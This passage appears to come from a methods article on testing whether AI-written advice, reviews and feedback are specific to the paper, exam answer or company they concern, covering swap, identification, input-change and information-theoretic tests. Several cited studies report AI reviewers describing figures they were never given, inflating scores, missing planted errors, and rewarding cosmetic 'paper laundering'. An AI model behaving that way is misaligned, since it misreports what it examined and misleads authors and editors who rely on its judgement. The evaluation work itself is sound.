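A generic comment can also pass the swap test because it mentions the paper's topic. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote that the paper should explain more fully its theory of how "message passing and consistency constraints" are related, so that readers could follow it. With another topic in place of those words, the request would suit almost any theoretical paper. But the original comment would probably match nothing in another paper's reviews, because those reviews are about something else.

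The matching rules make this more likely. GPT-4's instructions defined a rating of 6 as a common theme with different perspectives or suggestions, which fairly describes two generic comments on different papers. Liang and colleagues had good reason to discard matches rated 5 or 6, since these often disagreed with human judgement. The stricter rule makes the overlap on the same paper more trustworthy, but it also hides generic comments after a swap. GPT-4 also couldn't check whether a swapped comment was true of the other paper, because it saw only the two lists of criticisms.

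Even ordinary reviews of different papers barely overlap under a strict matching rule. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) had a language model group criticisms only if they stated the same problem in the same element of a paper. Reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped by 12.0% in the 2026 round and 21.3% in the 2027 round, while reviews of different papers overlapped by 0.2% and 0.1%. Gusev took the low overlap between papers as a sign that the model did not merge unrelated criticisms. But reviewers of different papers surely share more stock requests than that, so a hit rate near zero after a swap is weak evidence that the comments are specific.

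An evaluator can first test the matcher on deliberately generic comments that mention each paper's topic, such as "Test your method for X on more datasets." If the hit rate for these comments also falls sharply when they are swapped between papers, the matcher is reacting to the topic.

A more direct swap test would show the judge the other paper and ask whether the comment applies to it. The evaluator then has to know whether the other paper has the same flaw, because if it does, a comment that fits both papers is not a failure. *ActReview* (2026) includes a check for this. Its researchers wanted to pair papers with weaknesses they lacked, but a weakness could be present even if reviewers had not mentioned it. GPT-5.4 therefore read each paper and classified the weakness as present, absent or uncertain, and the researchers kept only the pairs it classified as absent. One of them inspected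 29 of these pairs and agreed with the classification in 27.

### Scores that include every comment

Instead of counting matched comments, *Reviewer2* (2024) compares whole reviews. It uses BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning:

specificity = similarity to the closest human review of the same paper − average similarity to the closest human review of another paper.

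A generic review should be about as similar to one paper's reviews as to another's, so its score should be near zero. Comments without a human counterpart now affect the score, but so do topic words, so repeating the paper's key terms could raise a review's score.

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) does without human reviews altogether. Its measure, ITF-IDF, penalises comments that an adviser repeats within a review or across papers. As *TreeReview* (2025) gives the formula, each comment scores

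log(m ÷ O) × log(W ÷ R),

and the final score averages this over the comments on each paper and then over the papers. Here m is the number of comments on the paper and O is how often this comment occurs among them. W is the number of papers, and R is the number of papers on which the adviser makes the comment. A similarity measure decides which comments count as the same.

If an adviser makes ten different comments on each of 100 papers, a comment that appears on only one paper scores log(10) × log(100) = 10.6, using natural logarithms. A comment that appears on half of the papers scores 1.6, and one that appears on all of them scores 0.

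Human reviews scored 6.04 on this measure, ahead of Claude Opus (4.09), Gemini (3.82) and GPT-4 (3.34). These models date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison favours the humans because many different people wrote the human reviews, one per paper, while each AI score describes a single model. One person who reviewed all the papers would probably repeat some complaints too.

The formula can also give brief advice a score of 0, even when it is specific. If the removal suggestion is the only comment on the test plan, then m and O are both 1, and log(1) = 0. Invented details can score well because the formula doesn't use the artifact. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) use the measure in *DIAGPaper* alongside a comparison with criticisms that senior reviewers had marked as valid or invalid. They note that a poor model can avoid matching the invalid criticisms just by writing incoherent ones, so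 they also consider how well it matches the valid ones.

### Finding a student's own feedback

In an identification test, the judge sees the artifact and needs no other reviews for comparison. Schaus and Ronval ran such a test on feedback for a mathematics exam that prospective engineering students in Belgium took in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had checked a picture of each handwritten answer against the grading criteria and written the student a paragraph of feedback. This feedback could have merely paraphrased the criteria, which were the same for everyone.

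The test used 442 exam copies and one trigonometry question. The judge, again Gemini 3.8 Flash, received a picture of each copy's answer and a list of feedback paragraphs in random order. One paragraph was written for that copy, and the others, the distractors, came from randomly chosen copies. The judge ranked the paragraphs by how well they suited the answer. Schaus and Ronval tested each copy four times, with lists of two, three, four and five paragraphs, for a total of 1,768 trials.

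Accuracy is the share of copies whose own feedback came first. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives credit for near misses: it is the average of 1 ÷ rank, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and third place 0.33. A judge that ranks n candidates at random can expect

accuracy = 1 ÷ n, and MRR = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ÷ n.

| Candidates | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance | MRR | MRR by chance |
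|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 50% | 0.980 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 20% | 0.944 | 0.457 |

The feedback clearly depended on the answers. With five candidates, the judge picked the wrong paragraph 46 times, and in 38 of those cases it ranked the right one second. Schaus and Ronval report that most of these errors involved nearly complete solutions that closely resembled each other, for which similar feedback is appropriate.

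### How much of the feedback could only be guessed?

A simple model, which is not part of Schaus and Ronval's analysis, turns accuracy into an estimate of how much feedback is generic. Suppose that a share g of the feedback is so generic that the judge can only guess, and that it always recognises the rest. Then

accuracy = 1 − g + g/n, which gives g = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 1/n).

With two candidates, g = 0.041 ÷ 0.5, or about 8%. With five, g = 0.104 ÷ 0.8, or 13%.

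If the model were right, g would be the same in both cases. Sampling error could explain some of the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy correspond to a g of 5% to 12% with two candidates and 10% to 17% with five, which overlap slightly. But the near misses don't fit the model. A judge that guessed among five paragraphs would rank the right one second in a quarter of its misses, or 11 or 12 out of 46, but the actual judge did so in 38.

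More likely, the judge usually narrowed the choice to two. Feedback written for one student may be easy to tell from most other feedback, but not from feedback for a student who made the same mistake. Each additional distractor is another chance to include such similar feedback.

An alternative model assumes that every distractor has the same probability s of being a perfect look-alike, and that the judge guesses among the right paragraph and its look-alikes. Accuracy with n candidates is then (1 − (1 − s)^n) ÷ (n × s). The result for two candidates gives s = 8.2%, which predicts 85% accuracy with five. The first model, with g = 8.2%, predicts 93%. The actual accuracy, 89.6%, is between the two, as expected if some answers have many look-alikes and others have few or none.

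The share g therefore depends on the distractors as well as the feedback, and an estimate of it means little unless the evaluator reports how many distractors there were and where they came from.

### Harder distractors

Random distractors make the test easy. Suppose a student solved everything except the last step. The judge can rule out feedback written for someone who left the page blank without reading any of the student's formulas. It could also pick "Almost perfect, but check your last step" over four paragraphs about weak answers, even though that feedback would suit many good answers. Schaus and Ronval could have made a harder test with the data they had by taking distractors from answers that met exactly the same grading criteria.

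Image captions have been tested this way for longer, because a caption like "a man on a street" fits many pictures. In *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018), people saw a caption with two images, only one of which it was written for. To find pairs that were easy to confuse, the researchers had a model caption 5,000 pairs of similar images and chose the 1,000 pairs whose captions shared the most words. An evaluator of advice could likewise choose the pairs of papers that received the most similar comments.

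Hard distractors matter in the final test even if a model has trained with them. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) describes models trained to write captions that let another model find the right image. Training with look-alike distractors instead of random ones improved the results slightly on two of three image collections. But the final test used random distractors, so it may have missed improvements that only matter when images are very similar.

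The similarity of the distractors affects what a matching test can show. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses several levels of similarity to test whether a language model's answers depend on who the user is. In the strictest comparison, the researchers replace a record in the user's profile with another user's record of similar content and relevance. In looser ones, they use a random user's record or swap the whole profile. If only the looser swaps make the answers worse, the records probably helped because of their topic and not because they belonged to this user.

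The same approach would work for comments on papers. An evaluator could first swap in a random paper, then one on the same topic, and finally one that also uses the same method and type of data. Comments that don't fit the random paper but still fit the one on the same topic depend on little more than the topic. Liang and colleagues' swaps within journals and categories fall between the first two levels, since a category as broad as biological sciences contains many topics.

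### An AI judge may notice what people do not

The choice of judge also affects the result. In *Communication breakdown* (2022), an AI model had to use a caption to pick the right image from a set of similar ones, with a 10% chance of guessing correctly. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with AI-written captions and 17.4% with human-written ones. Yet the researchers thought the AI captions hardly distinguished an image from the ones most like it. An AI judge may therefore match texts using cues that a human reader wouldn't notice. If so, a high score doesn't show that the intended reader would find the advice specific.

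Schaus and Ronval used the same model as writer and judge. They argue that this gave the judge no advantage, because the model wrote all the candidates and a preference for its own style could not favour the right one. This argument covers style but not mistakes the model makes in both roles. If the model misreads a blurred minus sign both when writing the feedback and when judging it, a comment on an error the student never made will look like a perfect match. Using a different model as judge, or better still a mathematics teacher, would make this less likely. Schaus and Ronval leave ratings by instructors and students to future work.

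### Matching only the recommendation

Feedback that repeats details of an artifact is easy to match to it, whatever the feedback recommends. *MARG* (2024) gives the example "There is only one baseline for comparison. You should add more." The researchers regard this comment as very generic, but note that readers may find it more specific when the paper has only one baseline, because it seems to show an understanding of the paper. An identification test has the same weakness, because if the distractors are comments on papers with several baselines, the judge can pick the right comment just by counting the baselines in the paper.

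Schaus and Ronval had a language model invent a student's solution, and their sample feedback on it also contains many such details. The feedback repeats the student's equation cos²(2x) = 1/3, names the negative root that the student forgot, gives the full solution and ends with advice not to omit the ± sign in equations of this kind. A judge could match the feedback to the student's solution by the equation alone. The final advice suits all students who forgot a root, and only them, so it is specific, but much less so than the feedback as a whole.

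Neither Liang and colleagues nor Schaus and Ronval removed such details before matching. An evaluator could do so and run the identification test twice, first on the full feedback and then on the recommendations alone. Suppose, in an invented example, that accuracy with five candidates falls from 90% to 40%. In the guessing model, g then rises from 12.5% to 75%, which would mean that most of the matches had relied on repeated details. A fall of that size would be a strong reason to doubt that the feedback was as specific as it had seemed.

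The editing needs care because some details are part of the recommendation. An editor can cut the number from "Remove the 12 questions that you also used for tuning", and the advice will still fit only plans with reused questions. If the editor also cuts "that you also used for tuning", the advice is no longer specific, and the developers can't tell which questions to remove. A sensible rule is to keep whatever the developers need to follow the advice, and to use distractors from other plans with reused questions to check how much the remaining details matter.

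## Does the advice change when the case changes?

Swap and identification tests use advice that has already been written. If an adviser asks for more baselines in a paper that has only one, these tests can't show whether the adviser would have written the same about a paper with five. To find out, an evaluator has to change the paper and ask for advice again.

An input-change test changes the details of a case when the evaluator already knows whether the advice should change. A decisive change alters a fact that the advice should depend on, while an irrelevant change leaves all such facts alone. The adviser has missed a decisive change if its advice stays the same, and any shift in the advice after an irrelevant change is spurious.

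For the removal suggestion, replacing the 12 reused questions in the test plan is a decisive change, and renaming the company is an irrelevant one. The evaluator needs to test both changes because either test is easy to pass alone. An adviser who tells everybody to "use more diverse data" will give the same advice after the company is renamed, and one who picks suggestions at random will usually give different advice after the questions are replaced.

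### Repeated runs on the same input

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a model wrote advice on saving and investing, and a second call to a model turned the advice into amounts. When the researchers ran the same prompt through both steps five times, the amounts varied, mostly because the advice itself differed between runs.

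Suppose the removal suggestion appears in a share p of runs on the original plan and a share q of runs on the altered plan. If the evaluator runs each version once, the chance that only one of the two answers contains the suggestion is

P(the answers differ) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If an AI is equally likely to give either of two answers, both for the original plan and for the altered one, the alteration has no effect, yet the answers to the two plans differ half the time. Two runs on the original plan would also differ half the time. An evaluator who doesn't know this baseline could mistake random variation for a response to the change.

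It is more informative to run each version many times and compare how often the suggestion appears. The table shows this comparison for three invented advisers.

| Adviser | Original plan | Company renamed | Reused questions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Stock | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic | 90% | 40% | 0% |

The stock adviser misses the decisive change. The erratic adviser responds to it, but also to the company's name, so the questions may not explain all of the drop from 90% to 0%.

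Detecting a small difference takes many runs. If the true share is 50% for both versions, 20 runs of each will often give shares that differ by 20 points, and gaps of up to 31 points fall within the usual 95% range. With 200 runs of each, that range shrinks to about 10 points.

Evaluators can also remove most of the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. Repeated runs then give nearly the same answer, but a harmless change of wording may still produce a different one. At that setting, several harmless rewrites of the artifact make a better baseline than repeated runs.

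### Seven strategic choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested whether business advice depends on the business. They had language models choose between two options in each of seven strategic dilemmas:

- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
- centralise or decentralise
- plan for the short term or the long term
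- compete or collaborate
- change radically or in small steps
- differentiate the product or sell a commodity at low cost
- automate work or use technology to augment workers

The researchers varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. They also varied the prompt, sometimes asking an open question and sometimes asking for pros and cons. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. That is about 300 for each model and dilemma if they spread them evenly.

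The researchers expected a mixture of choices if the models based their advice on the details of each situation, but the models usually favoured the same option. They preferred differentiation over commodities, augmentation over automation and the long term over the short term. According to the summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, the one exception was exploration against exploitation, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring, while other models leaned towards exploiting what a company already had.

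Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", because the favoured options are also the fashionable ones. They report that better prompts and richer information about the company had "limited effect". According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, detailed descriptions reduced the bias "only modestly".

When the prompt didn't require a choice, the models often recommended both options, such as differentiating the product and leading on cost. Romasanta and colleagues warn against such hybrids because they leave a company without a clear priority. Hybrids also resemble always-safe recommendations, because an adviser who recommends both options has little risk of choosing the wrong one.

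### Could one answer be right for every company?

A defender of the models could reply that they lacked the facts needed to decide. Knowing that a company is a start-up isn't enough to tell what its product costs to make or whether its customers care about anything except price. Without those facts, an adviser needs a default, which need not differ between start-ups and conglomerates.

Always giving a good default answer would also produce the clustering that the researchers found. Suppose differentiation is the better choice for 60% of companies, but the descriptions don't indicate which ones. An adviser who always recommends it is right 60% of the time, while one who recommends it at random to 60% of companies is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So we should expect good advice to vary only if the descriptions contain facts that favour different options.

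The reply doesn't establish that the models' defaults are good. Romasanta and colleagues trace them to the way people write about business online, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. These defaults could still be the better choice, but a word's popularity is poor evidence of that.

The reply also fails when a case contains a decisive fact. The Duisburg-Essen summary reports that models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. A test could describe the same company twice, once with enough cash for five years and once with enough for ten weeks. If experts agree beforehand that the company must address its cash shortage first in the second version, an adviser who recommends the same long-term investment in both has missed a decisive change.

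Specific details can overturn the default. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a pilot replication with 240 runs, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the dilemmas. When the prompt described a specific organisation, GPT-4o's recommendation reversed completely, and the share of its answers classed as direct rose from 72% to 98%. With two models, four dilemmas and three kinds of prompt, the study had only about ten runs per combination, so it is much weaker evidence than the original. But a complete reversal is hard to explain by chance, and suggests that the effect of context depends on which facts the prompt supplies. The original study shows convincingly that models share fashionable defaults, but it is less clear how often they keep to them when the facts point the other way.

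### Papers with broken reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, changed papers in ways that ought to matter to any reviewer. They describe a paper's research logic as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. A reviewer can notice a break between results, conclusions and finding from the paper alone.

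They started with papers that major AI conferences had accepted. A language model extracted each paper's research logic, broke one link and rewrote the affected passages. It made up to three altered versions of each paper, one for each kind of break:

| What the model altered | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech methods | It outperforms all existing models |
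| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy by 5% | It also achieves a gain of 7% that no experiment supports |
| Result | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause or reversed the direction of a causal claim. For the baseline, another model made four harmless versions of each paper. It switched sentences between active and passive voice, swapped American and British spelling, added small language errors or disturbed the layout. The 133 papers yielded 391 versions with broken logic and 540 harmless ones.

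Dycke and Gurevych then ran 12 AI reviewers on the originals and the altered versions. Most were general models with a reviewing prompt, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the others were systems designed or trained for peer review. The researchers measured how the review of each altered version differed from the review of the original in the number of soundness-related topics it discussed, the share of its statements that were positive, and its overall score. Broken logic should lead to more discussion of soundness, less praise and a lower score, and these changes should be larger than those caused by the harmless edits.

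It was not significantly larger for any of the 12 reviewers on any of the three measures. To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

z = |average effect of broken logic − average effect of harmless edits| ÷ standard deviation of the effects of harmless edits,

averaged over the three measures. The highest z was 0.126, so even for that reviewer the broken logic moved the reviews by only about an eighth of the ordinary variation. An artificial reviewer that always reported the planted flaw and lowered its score reached 1.702, which shows that the method can detect a reviewer that responds.

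That artificial reviewer was an easy case, though, because it paraphrased the same original review each time, so its reviews varied little otherwise. A real reviewer might notice some of the flaws without changing the averages much. If one review in five gained a single comment about the planted flaw, the average would rise by only 0.2 comments, which would be hard to detect among reviews that vary as much as these.

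*ProReviewer* (2026) used a more direct measure on 115 of the altered papers, counting how often the review listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. Three systems that prompt a large general model listed the error for 15% to 21% of the papers, and the best system, a much smaller model, listed it for 27%. In some of its failures, the best system mentioned the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. These rates may overstate how often the systems caught the errors, since a remark such as "the claims are too strong" could also appear in a review of the unaltered paper.

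Some of the planted flaws were clearer than others. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper unsound, but they agreed less on this question than on any other. For example, inserting the word "significant" may or may not create a false statistical claim, so an AI reviewer that ignores such an edit may not have missed anything important.

### Reviews that change for no good reason

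The reviews also changed a lot when the edits to the paper were harmless. For 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the statements in reviews of the original and harmless versions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared statements divided by the number of distinct statements in both reviews. The index ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, depending on the reviewer. If each review contains ten statements, an index of 0.57 means that about seven are the same, and 0.27 means about four. The matching of statements was only 78% accurate, but it seems that spelling and layout can change a large part of what an AI reviewer writes.

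The same reviewers thus varied when they should have been steady, and they showed no measurable response to the flaws. An evaluator who compared only the reviews of the original papers with those of the broken ones would have found many differences and might have mistaken them for a reaction to the flaws.

Cosmetic changes can also raise a paper's score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers using AI reviews of them, with no human involved. The rewriting was meant to leave the science unchanged, yet AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". Part of the increase may be deserved, because clear writing makes a paper better, so this test is less clean than one that only changes spelling.

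### Planted errors and newer reviewers

More recent tests show that some AI reviewers respond to many decisive changes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Deleted information isn't there to be read, so an adviser can notice the gap only if it knows what the paper should contain.

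Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a reviewer that objects to everything would catch most planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore tested reviewers on both clean and altered copies of 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning, with 357 planted errors in total. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected, so we can infer little about one model from another's result.

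These errors include mistakes in mathematics, numbers and citations, which may be easier to spot than a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. Dycke and Gurevych make a similar point about earlier studies with higher detection rates. To detect a mistake in a well-known formula, a model mainly needs to have memorized the formula.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores, and described figures that the researchers had not provided. Leaving out the figures removes the basis for any comment about them, so a reviewer that still comments on them is writing what reviews of such papers usually contain. Providing the figures slightly raised the scores and reduced the number of errors detected.

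### Naming a detail and using it

Suppose the chatbot developers receive the comment "Because you have 40 questions, consider a larger test." The evaluator changes the 40 to 4,000, and the new comment reads "Because you have 4,000 questions, consider a larger test." The adviser has updated the number but has not used it to decide what to recommend.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *CITED BUT NOT CONSULTED*, tested for this in legal verdicts. They gave language models the facts of a case and asked for a verdict that named the legal authority behind it, such as an article of a treaty. Then they kept the facts and swapped the authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The verdict should probably change when the question switches from whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, to whether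 it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

Seven models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. They had instructions to name it, and typically copied the name from the question into their opening sentence. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often, in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases about clauses in confidentiality agreements.

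However, 100% is the wrong benchmark for these figures, because two laws can lead to the same verdict. If Article 8 was violated in 15 of 30 cases and Article 3 in none, a perfect model's verdict would change between the two articles in 50% of cases. On this pair of articles, the verdicts of six smaller models changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, which by itself is compatible with fairly good judgement.

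The clearest evidence comes from the confidentiality agreements. In 12 of the 30 cases, the correct answers for the two clauses differed, so the verdict should have changed. The models changed their verdicts in six to eight of those 12 cases, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely or rank the models.

Sadhu and colleagues also measured a baseline for five models by rewording the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning. This changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. For every model, swapping the article changed more verdicts than rewording the question, so the authority probably had some influence. But about one verdict in six changed when only the wording did, and those changes are spurious.

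In another task, the models had to pick the correct holding (the legal rule a court applied) from five options. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. The models changed their answer in at most 21.7% of cases, and some never did. If the text already contains the reasoning, a good lawyer might also give the same answer without the name, so an evaluator has to be sure that the altered detail was needed before counting an unchanged answer as an error.

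### Repetition within one paper and across papers

When evaluators can't alter the artifacts, they can look for repetition in existing advice, since comparing reviews of different papers roughly approximates changing the input. A criticism that one reviewer makes of many papers with different flaws is probably generic, but if two reviewers make the same criticism of the same paper, the paper may have that flaw.

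Gusev studied how much reviews of the same paper repeat each other, measuring overlap as the number of problems that two reviews share divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. Between 2026 and 2027, overlap nearly doubled at ICLR, and the average number of new problems that a third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

AI use appears to explain some of the overlap. Gusev ran an AI-text detector on all the reviews. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones. A shared AI style could make criticisms look more alike than they are, but when a model rewrote human reviews from an outline of their points, overlap rose by only 0.9 points. Overlap also increased between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. ICLR's 2027 review form asked for "critical" weaknesses, which may have led reviewers to focus on the same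 few problems.

These results don't show that the criticisms were generic. Among shared problems, the proportion involving clarity, novelty or reproducibility fell from 28.1% to 21.7%, so stock complaints about these don't explain the rise, though stock requests for more experiments still could.

Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of different papers as well as reviews of the same paper. They turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning and style of a text, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. They used all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had classified 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated.

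AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the sections on weaknesses and questions alone, the difference rose to 0.35 standard deviations, so the summaries at the top of the reviews don't explain it.

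The difference was much larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers write new reviews of 60 of the papers:

| Who wrote the reviews | Average similarity across different papers |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers at ICLR | 0.470 |
| Claude | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.646 |

They call this a "hivemind" effect. As with the earlier repetition scores for Claude Opus and GPT-4, part of the gap exists because many different people wrote the human reviews. The AI-generated reviews at the conference may have resembled each other less because they came from many users, who presumably chose different models and prompts. The variety among human reviewers makes no difference to an author who gets a single review, but a conference that gave everyone the same AI reviewer would get results closer to the simulation's.

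Similar embeddings can reflect similar style as well as similar advice, but the AI reviewers also reused questions that suit almost any paper, such as "can you provide more details" and "how sensitive is the method". Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 13 of the 60 papers (21.7%), and GPT-5.1 used "if not, can you comment on" for 13.3%. The most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

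A question that opens with a stock phrase can still be specific. For example, "How does the method handle two sensors that fail at the same time?" makes sense for few papers. This may reconcile the repetition with the earlier finding that GPT-4's comments on one paper almost never matched the human reviews of another. Comments match only if they make the same criticism, while a phrase count includes the same stock phrase even when the criticisms differ. To test whether such a question is generic, an evaluator could add a paragraph to the paper that answers it and see whether the AI reviewer still asks it.

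## How much information does advice carry about its artifact?

An AI reviewer that asks every author "How sensitive is the method?" gives none of them information about their own paper. Information theory can quantify this, but an evaluator has to choose between measuring how improbable a statement is and measuring how closely the advice depends on the artifact.

### Improbable claims and dependent advice

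Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, measured how much a sentence says by how much it rules out:

content = 1 − P(sentence).

Their running example is a census of three people, each either male or female and either young or old. The census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The sentence "A is male and young, and B is female and young" is true in four of them. If all 64 are equally probable, the sentence's content is 1 − 4/64 = 0.94. "A is young or old" rules out nothing, so its content is 0.

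The content measure gives bold claims a high score whether or not they are true. A contradiction gets the maximum of 1, because it rules out everything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi called this result a paradox and proposed a different measure to avoid it, but according to *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (Coghill, 2025), the attempt fails.

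The content measure has a more practical problem with advice. Suppose an adviser tells every company that its chatbot will make fewer mistakes if the developers paint their office green. The claim is very improbable, so its content is close to 1. But every company gets the same advice, so nobody can learn anything about a particular test plan from it.

Mutual information is zero in this case. For one artifact x and one piece of advice y, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

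PMI(x; y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y).

P(y|x) is the probability that the adviser gives advice y for artifact x, and P(y) is the probability of the same advice across all artifacts. For the green office, both probabilities are 1, so the PMI is 0.

Now suppose that 20% of test plans reuse questions from tuning. An adviser makes the removal suggestion for 90% of these plans and, by mistake, for 2.5% of the others. Across all plans, the suggestion appears in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 20% of cases. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, the PMI between a plan with reused questions and the suggestion is log(0.9 ÷ 0.2) = 2.17. Mutual information is the average PMI over all combinations, weighted by how often each occurs:

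| Plan | Advice | Share of plans | PMI (bits) | Share × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses questions | Removal suggestion | 18% | 2.17 | 0.39 |
| Reuses questions | No such suggestion | 2% | −3.00 | −0.06 |
| All questions new | Removal suggestion | 2% | −3.00 | −0.06 |
| All questions new | No such suggestion | 78% | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The sum is 0.49 bits. A perfect adviser would reach 0.72 bits, which is the whole uncertainty about whether a plan reuses questions.

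An adviser would also reach 0.72 bits if it made the removal suggestion for every plan without reused questions and for no plan with them. Every suggestion would be wrong, but anyone who knew this pattern could tell from the advice which plans had the flaw. Mutual information measures how much the advice depends on the artifact, not whether the advice is correct.

Nor does it depend on what the reader already knows. The note "12 of your 40 questions come from the tuning list" has high mutual information with the plan, but the developers wrote that sentence themselves. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's relative measure covers this case:

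content of j given i = content of (i and j) − content of i.

If the plan i already implies the note j, the result is 0, so the note adds nothing to the plan. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure assumes an ideal reader who sees every logical consequence at once. For such a reader, "17 × 19 = 323" contains no information, but they accept that it may contain a lot for some people.

### Predicting one review from another

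Nobody can list every possible paper and every possible comment with their probabilities, as the table does for one flaw. But a language model can estimate the probability of any text, because it is trained to predict each next word (or part of a word) from the ones before it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used this to score peer reviews. They built on peer prediction, a method from 2005 that pays people according to how well their report predicts somebody else's report on the same thing:

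score = log P(the other review | this review).

When the target is another review, a sentence copied from the paper raises a review's score only if it makes the other reviewer's comments easier to predict. If the score instead measured how much more probable a review becomes once the model is given the paper, a review that copied sentences from the paper would score extremely well.

Lu and colleagues open with an invented review whose only comment on a paper's methods is that they "do not seem very rigorous". This hardly helps a reader guess what the next reviewer will criticise, except that it may be the methods. A review that names a missing comparison gives more reason to expect that the next reviewer will mention the same gap.

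One review can help the language model predict another just by revealing what the paper is about. For example, if it makes clear that the paper proposes a new learning algorithm, words such as "training" and "loss function" become more probable in the other review. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a second score, for which the model also reads the abstract, so a review that only restates the abstract does not improve the prediction.

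They tested both scores on reviews from ICLR 2020, when few reviewers could have used AI. In 500 trials, they replaced one human review with a review by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and recorded how much the score fell:

| Replacement | Average fall (standard deviation), without abstract | Average fall (standard deviation), with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.9 (20.5) | 5.4 (14.7) |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 (19.3) | 9.2 (14.2) |

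All four drops are statistically significant, and GPT-4's reviews lost less than GPT-3.5's, as expected. But the standard deviations of the changes are larger than their averages. The changes roughly follow a bell curve, which implies that the human review scored higher than GPT-4's in about 56% of trials without the abstract and 64% with it. Lu and colleagues designed the scores to reward reviewers over many reviews. A difference in the average is enough for that purpose, but not for judging a single review.

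### GEM, step by step

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turned this method into an estimate of mutual information, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). GEM scores a candidate review using a reference, which is another review of the same paper. The reference does not have to be especially good.

1. GPT-4o rewrites both reviews as lists of short judgements that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer criticizes" or "The reviewer suggests". This removes differences in style.
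2. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, reads the candidate's list and estimates the probability of the reference's list, word by word.
3. Llama estimates the same probability again without seeing the candidate's list.
4. The GEM score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. This is the PMI of the two lists, and its average over many papers estimates the mutual information.

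Suppose the reference contains the single judgement "The reviewer criticizes the lack of baselines". If Llama assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the candidate's list and 1 in 50 with it, the list makes the judgement 20 times as probable. The score is log(20), or 3.0 with natural logarithms. If the candidate's list fits every paper equally well, it should hardly change the probability, and the score should be close to 0.

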